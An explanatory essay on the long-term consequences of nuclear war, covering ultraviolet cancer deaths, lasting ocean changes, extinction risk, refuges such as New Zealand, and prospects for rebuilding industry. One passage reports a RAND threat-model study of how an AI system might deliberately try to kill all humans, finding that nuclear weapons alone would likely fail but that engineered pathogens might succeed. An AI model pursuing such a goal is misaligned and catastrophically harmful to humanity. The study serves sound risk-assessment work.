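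The preprint *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the first worldwide estimate of how this change in radiation would affect human health. It uses three existing simulations. Two, by Bardeen and colleagues (2021), cover the 15 years after a 5 Tg war between India and Pakistan and a 150 Tg war between the United States and Russia. The third, by Yook and colleagues (2025), covers the 10 years after a 5 Tg war and adds chlorine and bromine from burning cities. These additions raise the global ozone loss from about 25 percent in Bardeen's 5 Tg simulation to about 40 percent in Yook's.

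After the 5 Tg war, UV-B soon rises, peaks in the second year and then returns to normal. The peak is about 20 percent above normal in Bardeen's simulation and 55 percent above in Yook's. The two peaks are nearly the same in absolute terms, so part of the gap comes from a lower starting level in Yook's model. After the 150 Tg war, smoke at first cuts UV-B by about 90 percent within six months. As the smoke thins, ozone losses of up to 75 percent let more UV-B through, and by years 8 and 9 it is 40 percent above normal.

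To turn these changes into deaths, Xu and colleagues used a simple dose rule:

*relative change in skin cancer = C × relative change in ultraviolet dose*

Here *C* is a constant for each type of cancer, taken from earlier research. The researchers applied the rule to each country's population by age and sex, its existing death rates and the protection that darker skin gives. The three countries with the largest nuclear arsenals also have the largest changes in deaths. The table shows approximate totals by the end of the simulations, and the main type of skin cancer for the United States and China.

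| Country | Type | After 5 Tg (two simulations) | After 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Melanoma | 600 and 1,000 more | 740 fewer |
| Russia | Other skin cancers | 400 and 780 more | 460 fewer |
| United States | Melanoma | 400 and 950 more | 940 fewer |
| China | Other skin cancers | 300 and 570 more | 850 fewer |

Worldwide, the smaller war causes 5,300 extra deaths in Bardeen's simulation and 9,800 in Yook's. The larger war prevents 8,500 deaths, because six years of dim sunlight outweigh the later surge.

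Deaths continue long after the simulated period ends because ultraviolet damage adds up over a lifetime. Xu and colleagues assume that UV-B returns to normal after year 10 or 15 and stays there, but people already harmed remain at higher risk. A child who gets a severe dose in the second year may develop melanoma at 60. Over a hundred years, the extra deaths reach 21,200 in one simulation and about 75,000 in the other. After the 150 Tg war, the number of deaths avoided peaks at about 17,000 after roughly 70 years, then falls to 15,800 as deaths from the late surge in UV-B accumulate.

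These numbers are small for such a large event because a few years of stronger ultraviolet add little to a person's lifetime exposure. Someone who received 50 percent more ultraviolet for three years of an 80-year life would increase their lifetime dose by about 2 percent. Skin cancer killed about 72,000 people in 2000. At that rate, even 75,000 extra deaths over a century would raise the total by only about 1 percent.

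Some of the assumptions also look doubtful. Xu and colleagues keep the population at its level in 2000 and assume that nobody dies in the war or changes their habits. When they allow for famine in the 150 Tg case, the reduction in deaths shrinks from 17,000 to about 1,100. They estimate skin colour from local sunlight. This method underestimates how dark people's skin is in eastern Asia, so the figures for China are probably too high. Wearing hats and staying indoors at midday would lower the toll, while poor medical care would raise it.

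Crop losses could matter more than the cancers. In one field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite, extra UV-B early in the growing season cut grain yields by 12 to 20 percent. After a 150 Tg war, the surge in ultraviolet would arrive just as harvests were recovering. There has been little research on how plants would respond to cold and dim light followed by strong ultraviolet.

### Why the ocean might not return to its earlier state

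Harrison, Rohr and colleagues (2022) simulated the ocean after one war between the United States and Russia and several between India and Pakistan, and found the longest-lasting changes listed in the table. In the largest simulated war, sunlight falls by 70 percent and the world cools by 7 °C within months. The sea surface is coldest three to four years after the war, averaging 6 °C below normal, according to Nautilus' *What nuclear war means for the ocean*.

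Cold water is denser than warm water, so the chilled surface layer sinks and mixes with the water beneath it, carrying cold down and bringing nutrients up. When the smoke clears, sunlight can warm the surface again but cannot reach the deep water, which exchanges heat with the surface very slowly. North Carolina Sea Grant's *How would a nuclear war affect our climate and oceans* reports that the deep ocean would still be cooling after 30 years.

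Sea ice is a second mechanism because it reflects sunlight that open water would absorb, so a larger area of ice helps to keep itself frozen. In the largest war, Arctic sea ice expands by 10 million square kilometres, more than half its normal area, according to Rutgers' *Nuclear War Would Rewire the Physical, Biological and Ecological States of Oceans*. Snider (2022), in *New study focuses on the impact of nuclear war on the oceans*, writes that the ice reaches as far south as Shanghai and eventually settles at a higher level than before the war, outside anything in the historical record. The National Academies use the term *hysteresis* when a system does not return to its old state after the original cause is gone.

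The ocean surface and most marine life would take decades to recover. Deep water would probably stay altered for hundreds of years, and Arctic sea ice for hundreds or even thousands. In a summary for Ocean Carbon & Biogeochemistry, a network of ocean scientists, Harrison's team says the changes in nutrients and plankton last "for decades, possibly centuries". The longest estimates are the least certain because they depend on how well one model represents very slow mixing and ice.

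Less sunlight would at first mean much less plankton, the base of the marine food chain. Gruber (2022), an editor of the journal that published the study by Harrison's team, writes that plankton growth falls by more than half worldwide and stays below pre-war levels even after many decades. The team's own summary, which is the better guide here, describes a more mixed recovery. Global growth returns to normal about nine years after the war and is above normal by year 20, because extra nutrients feed plankton in the subtropics. In cold northern and southern seas, growth stays low for decades longer.

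Fish follow a similar course, with their total mass dropping by about 20 percent in the first decade. *Marine wild-capture fisheries after nuclear war* (2020) concludes that fishing could not make up for lost harvests, especially since people already overfish many stocks, though more intensive fishing might raise catches slightly for a time. Seaweed could provide some help, as parts of the tropics and subtropics would suit large farms.

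Corals may be in more danger than fish. Colder water dissolves more carbon dioxide, which reduces the supply of the mineral that corals and many shellfish use to build their skeletons and shells. The National Academies report simulations in which a standard measure of that supply falls by 0.1 units with 27 Tg of soot, 0.2 with 47 Tg and 0.35 with 150 Tg, and does not recover for at least 15 years. Some of the larger drops are in the western tropical Pacific and the Caribbean, where they could dissolve coral skeletons.

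Cooling could harm or help ecosystems on land. It would shorten the growing season in northern forests. In dry grasslands, it would slow evaporation, and the National Academies think many such regions would probably have moister soil. Records from 296 sites on the American Great Plains suggest that plants there might grow more in a cooler climate. But those records reflect ordinary differences in climate, so they are weak evidence of how plants would respond to a sudden drop of 10 °C.

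All the projected effects on the ocean depend on the amount of soot. Harrison's simulations cover 5 to 150 Tg of soot, and the lasting change in nutrients is proportional to how much sunlight the soot blocks. The ocean does not return to its old state even after the smallest simulated war. Nicole Lovenduski, a co-author, says in University of Colorado Boulder's *Large or small, nuclear war would wreak havoc on the ocean* (2023) that in the experiments "it really never recovered". But a permanent change can still be too small to matter much to people. If the lower soot estimates are right, most of the projected damage to the ocean and the ozone layer would not occur.

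How long soot stays aloft is also uncertain. After the same 5 Tg injection, the amount of soot in the stratosphere falls to about a third in two to three years in one climate model and in about eight years in another. Xu's estimates come from the second model, so they would probably be smaller if the soot cleared faster.

### What later generations would inherit

People born 30 or more years after the war would escape most of the health damage. The ozone layer would have recovered before their birth, and the results from Hiroshima and Nagasaki give little reason to expect them to inherit their parents' cancers. Any extinctions would be permanent, and land downwind of missile fields and other ground targets would still be contaminated, so food there might need testing for a century. If the war had produced a lot of soot, they would also have colder seas, poorer northern fisheries and perhaps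 ports that froze for part of the year.

None of these effects seems able to prevent recovery on its own. Caesium would contaminate some regions much more heavily than others, and it decays. The extra ultraviolet radiation would last a few years, and the estimated cancer deaths are far too few to shrink a population. The ocean changes would last longest but would mainly hurt fishing and shipping, and wild sea fish supply only a tiny share of the world's calories. Sea ice is the most likely exception, because a large enough expansion could keep northern farmland cold long after the smoke had gone, but simulations so far show most of the warmth over farmland returning within about a decade.

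The slow effects would matter more to people already struggling. A community with little fertiliser, no radiation meters and only one fertile valley could lose the use of that valley to caesium contamination, or lose its first good harvests to the surge in ultraviolet radiation. Such damage could delay rebuilding by years or decades in some places, even if most of the world's land remained safe to farm.

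## Could a nuclear war end the human species?

A nuclear war would probably not end the human species, even if the nuclear powers fired every weapon they have. If a war killed 99.9 percent of humanity, about eight million people would still be alive. Ladish puts the chance of extinction below 1 percent for a war in which powers such as the United States, Russia and China use their complete arsenals (*Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*). Rodriguez thinks extinction within a generation would be very unlikely even if 90 percent of people had died and a nuclear winter had begun (*What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*). Scouras sees no credible scenario in which humans fail to survive and repopulate the Earth (*Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, 2019).

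These probabilities are judgements, since nobody can measure them. Readers can check them by asking what it would take for each cause of death in a nuclear war to kill everyone, including farmers in central Africa and shepherds in Tasmania.

### Blast and fallout

Ladish deliberately starts with an extreme case, in which 14,000 warheads of one megaton each are detonated. That is more warheads than exist today, each with roughly ten times the typical yield. Each explosion would knock down most houses across 155 square kilometres, so if no blasts overlapped, together they would do this across about 2.2 million square kilometres. Ladish compares this with 10.2 million square kilometres of urban land, but he calculated that figure from the Earth's whole surface, including the oceans. The true figure is nearer 3 million, so on his assumptions the blasts could cover almost three quarters of the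 world's urban land.

His conclusion still holds, because the assumed yield is so large. Blast area grows more slowly than yield, and a 100-kiloton warhead flattens only about 33 square kilometres. 14,000 warheads of that size would flatten 0.3 percent of the world's land. Most countries would also escape bombing in a real war, since nobody has a reason to bomb neutral states in Africa or South America.

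Fallout could cover much more ground. Ladish estimates that a one-megaton explosion at ground level contaminates about 8,000 square kilometres so heavily that most people without shelter would die. If the contaminated areas didn't overlap, 14,000 such explosions would cover 112 million square kilometres, or three quarters of all land. The same number of 100-kiloton warheads would contaminate roughly a tenth as much, 7 or 8 percent of all land. Rodriguez scales down a 1983 calculation and gets a similar result, that today's American and Russian arsenals might contaminate up to 7.5 percent of the Northern Hemisphere's land to a lethal level. Since 95 percent of people live on a tenth of the land, an area that size could contain billions of them.

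Fallout would miss many people. Explosions high above cities leave little of it nearby, and wind spreads the rest unevenly. Debris that rises high enough to cross hemispheres mostly comes down after the lethal isotopes have decayed. Where fallout is heavy, Ladish thinks people could build a shelter in a day or two with a shovel and some boards.

Wrecked nuclear power stations would add longer-lasting contamination. The world has about 440 civilian reactors, and some would probably melt down in a large war. But Australia has only one, and the Chernobyl accident contaminated an area equal to about 2 percent of Australia, most of it far below lethal levels. Weapons designed to produce long-lived fallout are a more serious threat in theory, because the radiation could outlast people's supplies. Ladish estimates that covering the Earth with their fallout would cost about as much as the largest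 existing arsenals and would have no military purpose.

### Cold and famine

Cold is the only effect that would reach every country, and Ladish thinks it accounts for most of the remaining risk. To kill everyone, the cold would have to stop food production everywhere, including the tropics and the southern coasts, for longer than any group could live on stored food, fish and whatever it managed to grow.

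The famine estimates by Xia and colleagues fall well short of human extinction. Even with 150 Tg of soot, roughly a billion people have enough to eat in the second year, and harvests never reach zero. In an earlier simulation with the same amount of soot, summers in the Northern Hemisphere are 10 to 30 °C colder after a year, while the equator is about 5 °C colder. Luke Oman, who worked on that simulation, put the chance that such a nuclear winter would cause extinction at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

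Oman's estimate matters because it assumes the severe winter. Ladish finds the lower soot estimates from Los Alamos more convincing, and he hopes military planners would avoid burning cities, though he can't check this because the war plans are secret. But the case for human survival doesn't depend on either point.

Food stores also last longer when fewer people eat from them. If the world holds nine months of food for eight billion people, the same stock would feed eight million for 750 years. Most of it would rot long before then, and much of it would be out of reach. Rodriguez still expects leftover supplies to keep a small population alive for several years to a few decades, which could cover the worst of a nuclear winter.

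Prehistory also provides a little evidence. Researchers once thought that the eruption of the Toba supervolcano 74,000 years ago had nearly wiped out humanity, but according to *Extinction of the human species*, more recent evidence suggests that it did not. People then had no grain stores, but unlike most people today, they knew how to live without farms and shops.

### New Zealand and south-eastern Australia

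In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that New Zealand and the south-east of Australia are unlikely targets and that the sea would protect them from the worst of the cold. He finds it hard to see why they would not keep most of their technology and institutions. If he is right, a nuclear winter would cause neither extinction nor a permanent worldwide collapse.

Michael Aird, in *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*, agrees that New Zealand would probably escape attack and extreme crop losses, but he thinks it could still collapse, perhaps years later. Trade would suddenly stop. Huge numbers of people, perhaps more than a billion, might try to get in, and panicking governments or starving populations might attack. The shock of seeing most of the world die could also transform the country's politics. He thinks its institutions would probably change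 in major ways, and that the changes could easily be for the worse.

The arrival of refugees looks like a less serious danger than the loss of trade, because very few of a billion refugees would have a ship and the fuel to cross the ocean. Losing trade would matter more because New Zealand makes few of the parts that its machinery needs. Food is also less secure than Ord's argument suggests. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* concludes that, at current production levels, New Zealand's frost-resistant crops could not feed all its citizens after a nuclear war. The country would have to plant more of them, grow food in greenhouses and its warmest districts, or rely on livestock that eat hardy grasses.

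*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on which places could best withstand nuclear war, large eruptions, pandemics and the loss of electricity. It finds no place resilient to all of them. Australia did best overall, but even Australia would need continued trade and international cooperation. The comparison rests partly on how often studies mention each country or its features, and the paper warns against reading it as a ranking.

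These objections are reasons to doubt that a modern society would survive, but much weaker reasons to think that everyone in New Zealand would die. If the power grid failed and nine tenths of the population starved, about half a million people would remain, on islands with pasture, fisheries and a mild climate. The refuge argument is therefore strong evidence against extinction and weaker evidence against collapse.

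### How few people would be enough?

A *minimum viable population* is the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez uses a range of 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, writes of "a few thousand people" in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). Eight million survivors would be thousands of times either estimate.

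The threshold is not sharp. A smaller group would suffer more inherited disease but would not necessarily die out. Rodriguez gives the example of the roughly ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. A larger group might be healthy genetically and still starve in a drought. For this reason, her own estimate of where extinction becomes more likely than not is well above the genetic minimum:

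| Share of humanity killed | Survivors | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million | Very unlikely, even with a nuclear winter |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely, even after a nuclear and biological war |
| 99.999% | 80,000 | Below 50%, if the climate and infrastructure are intact |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | Above 50% |

Survivors would need skills that many of them lack. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where Inuit hunters had lived for centuries, because they did not know how to hunt there. Rodriguez replies that between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and that others would have knives, matches, tarpaulins and survival manuals while they learned to feed themselves. Many subsistence farmers live in the tropics, where the cooling would be mildest, although weaker monsoons could ruin their harvests.

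Survivors might also be too scattered to have children with anyone outside their own band. If 800,000 people lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. But people would gather near rivers, roads and ruined cities, and some cars and radios would work for a few years. A bigger danger is that bands might avoid one another for fear of violence or infection. Rodriguez doubts that thousands of separate groups would all keep avoiding one another for a generation.

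Her main argument uses a simple formula. If each of *n* groups has the same chance *p* of dying out, and their fates are independent, then:

*chance of extinction = pⁿ*

Suppose eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If the survivors live in 80 groups of 100,000 instead, the chance rises to 45 percent, but this assumes that a group the size of a small city is as likely to die out as a group of 10,000, which Rodriguez finds implausible.

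The weak point is the assumption of independence. She acknowledges that a nuclear winter would affect every group at once, and that the same grief and distrust might make cooperation harder everywhere. Suppose there is a chance *c* of some shock that kills every group. The formula then becomes:

*chance of extinction = c + (1 − c)pⁿ*

If *c* is 1 percent, the risk for the 800 groups rises from about 0.03 percent to slightly over 1 percent. Adding more groups can't bring it below 1 percent. The risk of extinction therefore depends mainly on whether anything could kill scattered people everywhere at about the same time.

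Ordinary natural disasters kill far too few people to end the species. In 1931, their deadliest year in the past century, they killed just under 0.2 percent of the world's people. Rodriguez worries more about a case in which all the survivors live in one region, such as part of Australia, where a single drought, epidemic or further war could kill them all. She describes her work as a first step, and spent only about an hour on natural shocks and an hour or two on fighting between survivors.

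### Starr's mass extinction and RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Steven Starr of Physicians for Social Responsibility gives the bleakest account, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*. He writes that a war fought with American and Russian strategic weapons could produce up to 180 million tonnes of smoke, blocking up to 70 percent of sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere and 35 percent in the Southern. The farmland of North America and Eurasia would freeze every day for one to three years, and there would be no growing seasons for perhaps a decade. He expects most humans and large animals to starve in a mass extinction like the one that ended the dinosaurs.

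Starr grants that it is debatable whether any humans would survive, but he thinks the question distracts from how terrible the war would be. He and Ladish disagree less than their titles suggest. Ladish also thinks most people would starve in the severe scenario, and humans could survive a mass extinction, which only means that many species die out. By Starr's figures, the Southern Hemisphere would still get about two thirds of its sunlight. He asks whether the last survivors could live in a radioactive and toxic environment, but he doesn't estimate how much of the world would be too contaminated to live in.

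In 2025, Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND tried to describe how an AI system might deliberately kill every human. They hypothesized that no scenario would clearly work, then looked for one that would. They concluded that even launching all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would most likely leave survivors. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that people are too numerous and dispersed to target directly, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Bombing the places with the most flammable material would still produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

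This is a harder test than an ordinary war, because the imagined attacker is trying to cause extinction, while generals would have no reason to kill farmers in neutral countries. The team was also willing to reject its own hypothesis, judging that engineered pathogens might plausibly kill everyone and that a few hundred million tonnes of extremely potent greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

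### What could make the low estimates wrong

A nuclear war would most plausibly lead to extinction in combination with something else. A pathogen that would leave too many survivors on its own might be deadly enough if warheads also hit the remaining population centres, according to a RAND report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025). A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* thinks Ord's estimate of the direct risk from nuclear war is too high, but warns that a war could release biological weapons while disrupting the defences against them. An epidemic is also one of the few shocks that could reach many scattered groups, though it would spread slowly among people who seldom travelled.

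The second disaster might come much later. RAND's report warns that a viable population could still face a high risk of extinction because it would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". The danger from natural catastrophes looks small. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, that natural causes carry less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of extinction per year. Over a thousand years of living in small numbers, this adds up to about 0.1 percent. Survivors of a nuclear war could be more vulnerable than their prehistoric ancestors, but the risk would have to be many times higher to become large. Leftover weapons and pathogens are a greater concern because the prehistoric record includes nothing like them.

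Larger arsenals would also raise the risk, as Ladish acknowledges. The world once had about 70,000 warheads, nearly six times as many as now. Fallout increases roughly in proportion to total explosive yield, so ten times today's yield, all exploded at ground level, could in principle contaminate most of the world's land. Soot would increase more slowly because additional warheads would hit cities that had already burned or places with less fuel. New kinds of weapon that could find and kill survivors would pose a separate risk.

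The reasoning itself could also be mistaken. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that researchers have overlooked something important, and that if they have, the chance of extinction is 1 in 2. That alone gives a risk of 1 in 2,000, which is 5 to 50 times Oman's estimate. These numbers are invented, but they show why it is hard to justify a figure as low as 1 in 100,000 for an event that has never happened. A figure such as Ladish's "below 1 percent" is much easier to defend.

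The history of the subject supports both caution and scepticism. In 1942, physicists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations showed that this was virtually impossible. Scouras recounts that people later feared extinction from worldwide fallout, then from ozone loss, and then from nuclear winter. He thinks some campaigners exaggerated these threats to help the case for disarmament. But fallout and nuclear winter were real discoveries. Scientists made them only after governments had built the weapons, and it took almost forty years to discover nuclear winter, so another such discovery is possible.

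The low estimates depend most heavily on the assumption that some food would still grow near the equator and on the southern coasts. If independent models showed harvests failing completely in both places for several years, the estimates would have to rise, because survival would then depend on stored food, fishing and untested foods.

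## If industrial civilisation collapsed, would it be rebuilt?

Industry would probably return after a collapse, but it could take anywhere from a few decades to thousands of years. Much depends on whether any industrial region still works after the war, because its factories could supply everyone else with pumps, tractors and transformers. Without such a region, people would have to repeat part of the industrial revolution, with far more knowledge than the first inventors had but less coal near the surface. No society has ever completely lost modern industry and then regained it, so the evidence consists of models, analogies and judgement.

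### How factories far from the bombs could stop

Industries depend on one another in loops. Power stations need fuel, and the pipelines and refineries that supply it need electricity. Fertiliser plants need natural gas, and mines need diesel, explosives and spare parts, often from other continents. A short break in one of these loops does little harm because most firms keep some supplies in reserve. If the break outlasts those reserves, even factories with undamaged buildings and healthy workers stop.

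The fastest way to break many loops at once is a *high-altitude electromagnetic pulse*. When a warhead explodes above the atmosphere, its gamma rays knock electrons out of the air molecules below. The moving electrons emit a burst of radio energy, which causes a surge of voltage in electronics and power lines, like a more powerful lightning strike. The burst can reach any place from which the explosion would be above the horizon. For an explosion at height *h* above an Earth of radius *R*, the distance along the ground is:

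*reach = R × arccos(R / (R + h))*

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion at a height of 400 km reaches about 2,200 km in every direction. According to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023), one explosion could affect the whole contiguous United States.

The amount of damage the pulse would do is less certain. Ruhl (2023) recounts in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* that the American Starfish Prime test of 1962 produced an unexpectedly large pulse. It put out some street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away, but most of the islands' power stayed on. Modern electronics are more sensitive, and the long lines of a continental grid would pick up more of the surge.

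The worst case is the loss of many large power transformers. Moersdorf and colleagues write that these are often highly customised and take 12 to 24 months to make. That is the time with suppliers working normally and no queue. If a continent lost 1,000 transformers and the surviving factories could send it 100 a year, the last district would wait ten years for power. (These two numbers are invented.)

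Chan and colleagues argue that even in a limited nuclear war, the combatants could target trading chokepoints and infrastructure, which would disrupt supplies of food, essential medicine, fossil fuels and fertiliser. A country that had not been hit might then run short of diesel within months and of tractor parts within a few years. In their model, expected deaths peak at 250 to 550 detonations, so they want researchers to prioritise medium-sized wars. They also admit that nobody understands well how supply chains would fail.

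### Farming and trade without industry

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how much food farmers could grow if the power went off worldwide and stayed off. They fitted a statistical model to maps of present-day yields for wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which supply 57 percent of the calories people eat. The model relates the yield on each patch of land to its climate, soil, irrigation, nitrogen, pesticides and machinery. They then changed the inputs to match a world without industry.

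In the first year, farmers can still run their machines, because the world stocks about 147 million tonnes of diesel and farming uses 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. But electric irrigation pumps stop immediately, and fertiliser and pesticide use falls by about 90 percent. From the second year, farmers have no fuel, factory-made fertiliser or pesticides. People have slaughtered most livestock for food. Cattle pull the ploughs, one animal for every five hectares, and their manure is the only nitrogen that farmers add.

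| Crop | Yield loss in year 1 | Yield loss from year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Farms that now use the most machinery and chemicals would lose the largest share of their harvest. North America and Oceania would lose almost 48 percent from the second year, while Africa would lose about 26 percent over both periods. Half of today's harvest could still feed more than half as many people as the full harvest does now, because animals eat much of the maize and soybeans, which people could eat instead.

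The true losses could well be larger. The team had no worldwide data on improved crop varieties, and expects that omitting them makes the estimated losses too low. It also assumes that farmers can still transport food and supplies to some extent. The model compares different farms as they are today, so it doesn't measure what happens when a farm loses its tractors. Farmers who now work without machines have done so all their lives. Without tractors, a 500-hectare grain farm in Kansas would need 100 trained draught animals, plus harnesses and people who knew how to use them.

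*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) applies these losses to a map of which countries sold food to which in 2022. In its model, a country whose yield falls by 30 percent cuts all its exports by 30 percent, and no country finds new suppliers. If industry is lost, most countries lose 25 to 50 percent of their food imports. In a nuclear winter with 37 Tg of soot, most lose 50 to 100 percent, although wheat yields typically fall by a similar amount in both cases. Imports fall further in the nuclear winter because the cold is worst in Russia, Canada and the United States, which leaves Australia as the only major wheat exporter.

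If a war causes both disasters, many countries lose 70 to 100 percent of their imports. Removing the combatants from the trade network as well makes little difference to total imports, because the cold has already ruined so much of the harvest.

The model assumes that a country's exports fall in proportion to its harvest, which is optimistic. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of food, eats 80 and sells 20. If it loses 30 percent of its harvest, the model has it sell 14 of the remaining 70 tonnes and eat 56, but a frightened government would probably keep all 70. The model also assumes that countries can't find new suppliers, which is pessimistic, because a hungry country with something to sell would look for them.

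### If an industrial region survives

A war between northern powers might leave the cities of Australia, Brazil, Indonesia or South Africa standing. It is harder to say whether their industry would keep running without trade with the rest of the world, because no country makes everything its factories need.

A very large economy would probably fare best, because a smaller one would have to give up more of its industry. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) imagines that the United States loses all its crops and foreign trade. It concludes that American industry is diverse enough that the country may be able to keep most of it, and that large food reserves would allow time to build up other sources of food. But the scenario leaves infrastructure undamaged and kills nobody directly, and the United States would be one of the first targets in a large nuclear war.

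A country could lose some technologies without collapsing, though. If it could no longer get advanced microchips, it might still make steel, cement, fertiliser and simple engines, much as industrial countries did in 1950. Its engineers would still be alive, and they would have working machines to copy. If there were one such region, I would be surprised if the rest of the world had to wait many centuries for electricity. Recovery elsewhere would mostly depend on shipping, training and who got the first transformers, and I'd guess it would take decades.

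The resilient foods in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) also depend on this case. Moersdorf and colleagues, including Rivers, point out that most such measures need industry in some way.

### If no industrial region survives

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that humanity would probably recover even if a catastrophe killed 99 percent of people, though it could take centuries. Unlike the first farmers, the roughly 80 million survivors would have wheat, maize and cattle improved by thousands of years of breeding, as well as libraries and ruins full of useful objects.

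Rodriguez considers how survivors could rebuild in a draft that draws on *The Knowledge*, Lewis Dartnell's book about rebuilding civilisation from scratch. Farmers can get potassium from wood ash, nitrogen from manure and phosphorus from crushed bones. Seed vaults hold old crop varieties, and hoes and scythes are easy to make. Rodriguez thinks that this kind of farming, done well, would let one worker support five others, close to what Britain achieved after its agricultural revolution. Industry needs that surplus to feed miners, smiths and other workers who don't farm.

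Scrap metal would save a great deal of work. Smelting iron from ore takes a furnace, a lot of carbon and some skill, but a smith only has to heat and reshape the steel from a fallen bridge. The ruins would also contain copper wire, glass, and aluminium, which nobody could smelt from ore without electricity. Rodriguez expects surviving infrastructure to be only beginning to decay after 100 years. That seems too hopeful for rubber, batteries and electronics, but someone can still learn how to build a generator by studying a rusted one.

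Books would help recovery less than one might expect. *Population After a Catastrophe*, a forum post by a researcher at the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, notes that information about hydroelectric plants does not give anyone the expertise to run one. Machinists and welders learn largely by practice, so their skills would be lost if a generation had nothing to practise on. Rodriguez thinks recovery looks much harder once everyone who saw the old systems working has died. Still, people can rediscover a lost skill by trial and error, and textbooks would help them avoid many of the errors. Lost know-how should therefore slow recovery but not prevent it.

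### Is there enough coal left?

Early industrialists burned coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and much of that coal is gone. *Population After a Catastrophe* cites Dartnell's worry that depleted fossil fuels would make a second industrial revolution harder. MacAskill, who shares this worry, thinks 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialise without accessible coal. He sees this as a further reason to leave the remaining deposits in the ground.

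Some coal remains easy to mine, because today's opencast mines expose thick seams that people could work with shovels, at least until the pits flooded. Most of the remaining oil is much harder to reach without modern drilling.

Charcoal can replace coal in ironmaking, and Brazil still uses it on a large scale, but it takes a lot of woodland. In round numbers, suppose a tonne of iron takes one tonne of charcoal, a tonne of charcoal takes five tonnes of wood, and a hectare of managed woodland grows five tonnes of wood a year. Each tonne of annual iron production then needs one hectare of woodland. Making thirty million tonnes a year, roughly the world's steel output in 1900, would need 300,000 square kilometres, about the area of Italy. A world with few people could spare that much land, and scrap would reduce the need for new iron.

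Wood would be a poor substitute for coal in all its other uses, such as running railways and heating cities. Survivors would have to rely more on water and wind power, which would tie factories to particular places until they rebuilt a grid. Fuel shortages could plausibly add centuries to a recovery. I know of no calculation showing that they would make recovery impossible, but that is hard to rule out.

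### Was the industrial revolution a lucky accident?

Farming arose independently in several parts of the world after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago. Rodriguez takes this as good evidence that people would reinvent it if they had to. Industrialisation happened only once. But she points out that ideas and goods travelled so widely by then that British methods spread before anyone else had time to develop their own, so we can infer little from a single case about how rare the conditions were.

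Historians disagree about what conditions industrialisation requires. Some believe that a growing market was enough, and that the Roman Empire or Song dynasty China, which had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines, could have industrialised with better luck. Others think abundant natural resources were essential, including those taken from colonies. Still others add requirements such as educated inventors, a culture of innovation, and wages high enough to make machines worth buying.

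Rodriguez turns this uncertainty into numbers by treating industrialisation as a random event with a constant chance of happening each year. If the average wait after the start of farming is *m* years, then:

*chance of industry within t years = 1 − e^(−t/m)*

Her best guess for *m* is 10,000 years, which gives a 90 percent range of about 500 to 30,000 years. Her pessimistic value is 90,000 years. The actual wait was roughly 10,000 years, so on the best guess 63 percent of histories would have industrialised by now, and on the pessimistic one only 11 percent. (She says she was aiming for 50 and 10 percent.)

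These waiting times apply to people who have never seen an engine. Survivors would know that steam power, vaccines and electric motors work, and copying is much easier than inventing. High wages, one ingredient of industrialisation, might even be more common after a catastrophe. Some historians trace Britain's high wages partly to the Black Death, which made labour scarce, and a nuclear war would make it scarce again. If the knowledge survives, the objection that industrialisation depended on luck therefore seems weaker.

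### What could prevent recovery altogether

A permanent failure to rebuild requires an obstacle that lasts or keeps coming back. Rodriguez has become more worried about lasting obstacles since she wrote her draft. Extreme global warming could make farming much harder than it was for the earliest farmers, and temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. Soot from a nuclear war would hide this warming for a decade or so but would not remove the carbon dioxide causing it.

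A series of collapses could also end in permanent stagnation, even if recovery from any one of them was likely. Each new war or epidemic could kill the few people who had relearned a trade, and each attempt at rebuilding would use up some of the accessible coal and scrap. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, an essay on the prospects after catastrophes, defines recovery as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which a civilisation can cause its own collapse. On that definition, a society that has just recovered will soon be able to destroy itself again, and would then have fewer resources for rebuilding.

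### Would there be enough people?

Industrialisation does not require billions of people. The world had about one billion in 1800, when Britain was already industrialising, and a war that killed nine tenths of humanity would leave 800 million. If their numbers then grew by 1 percent a year, the time needed to reach eight billion would be:

*ln(8 billion / 800 million) / ln(1.01) ≈ 231 years*

At 0.1 percent a year it would take about 2,300 years.

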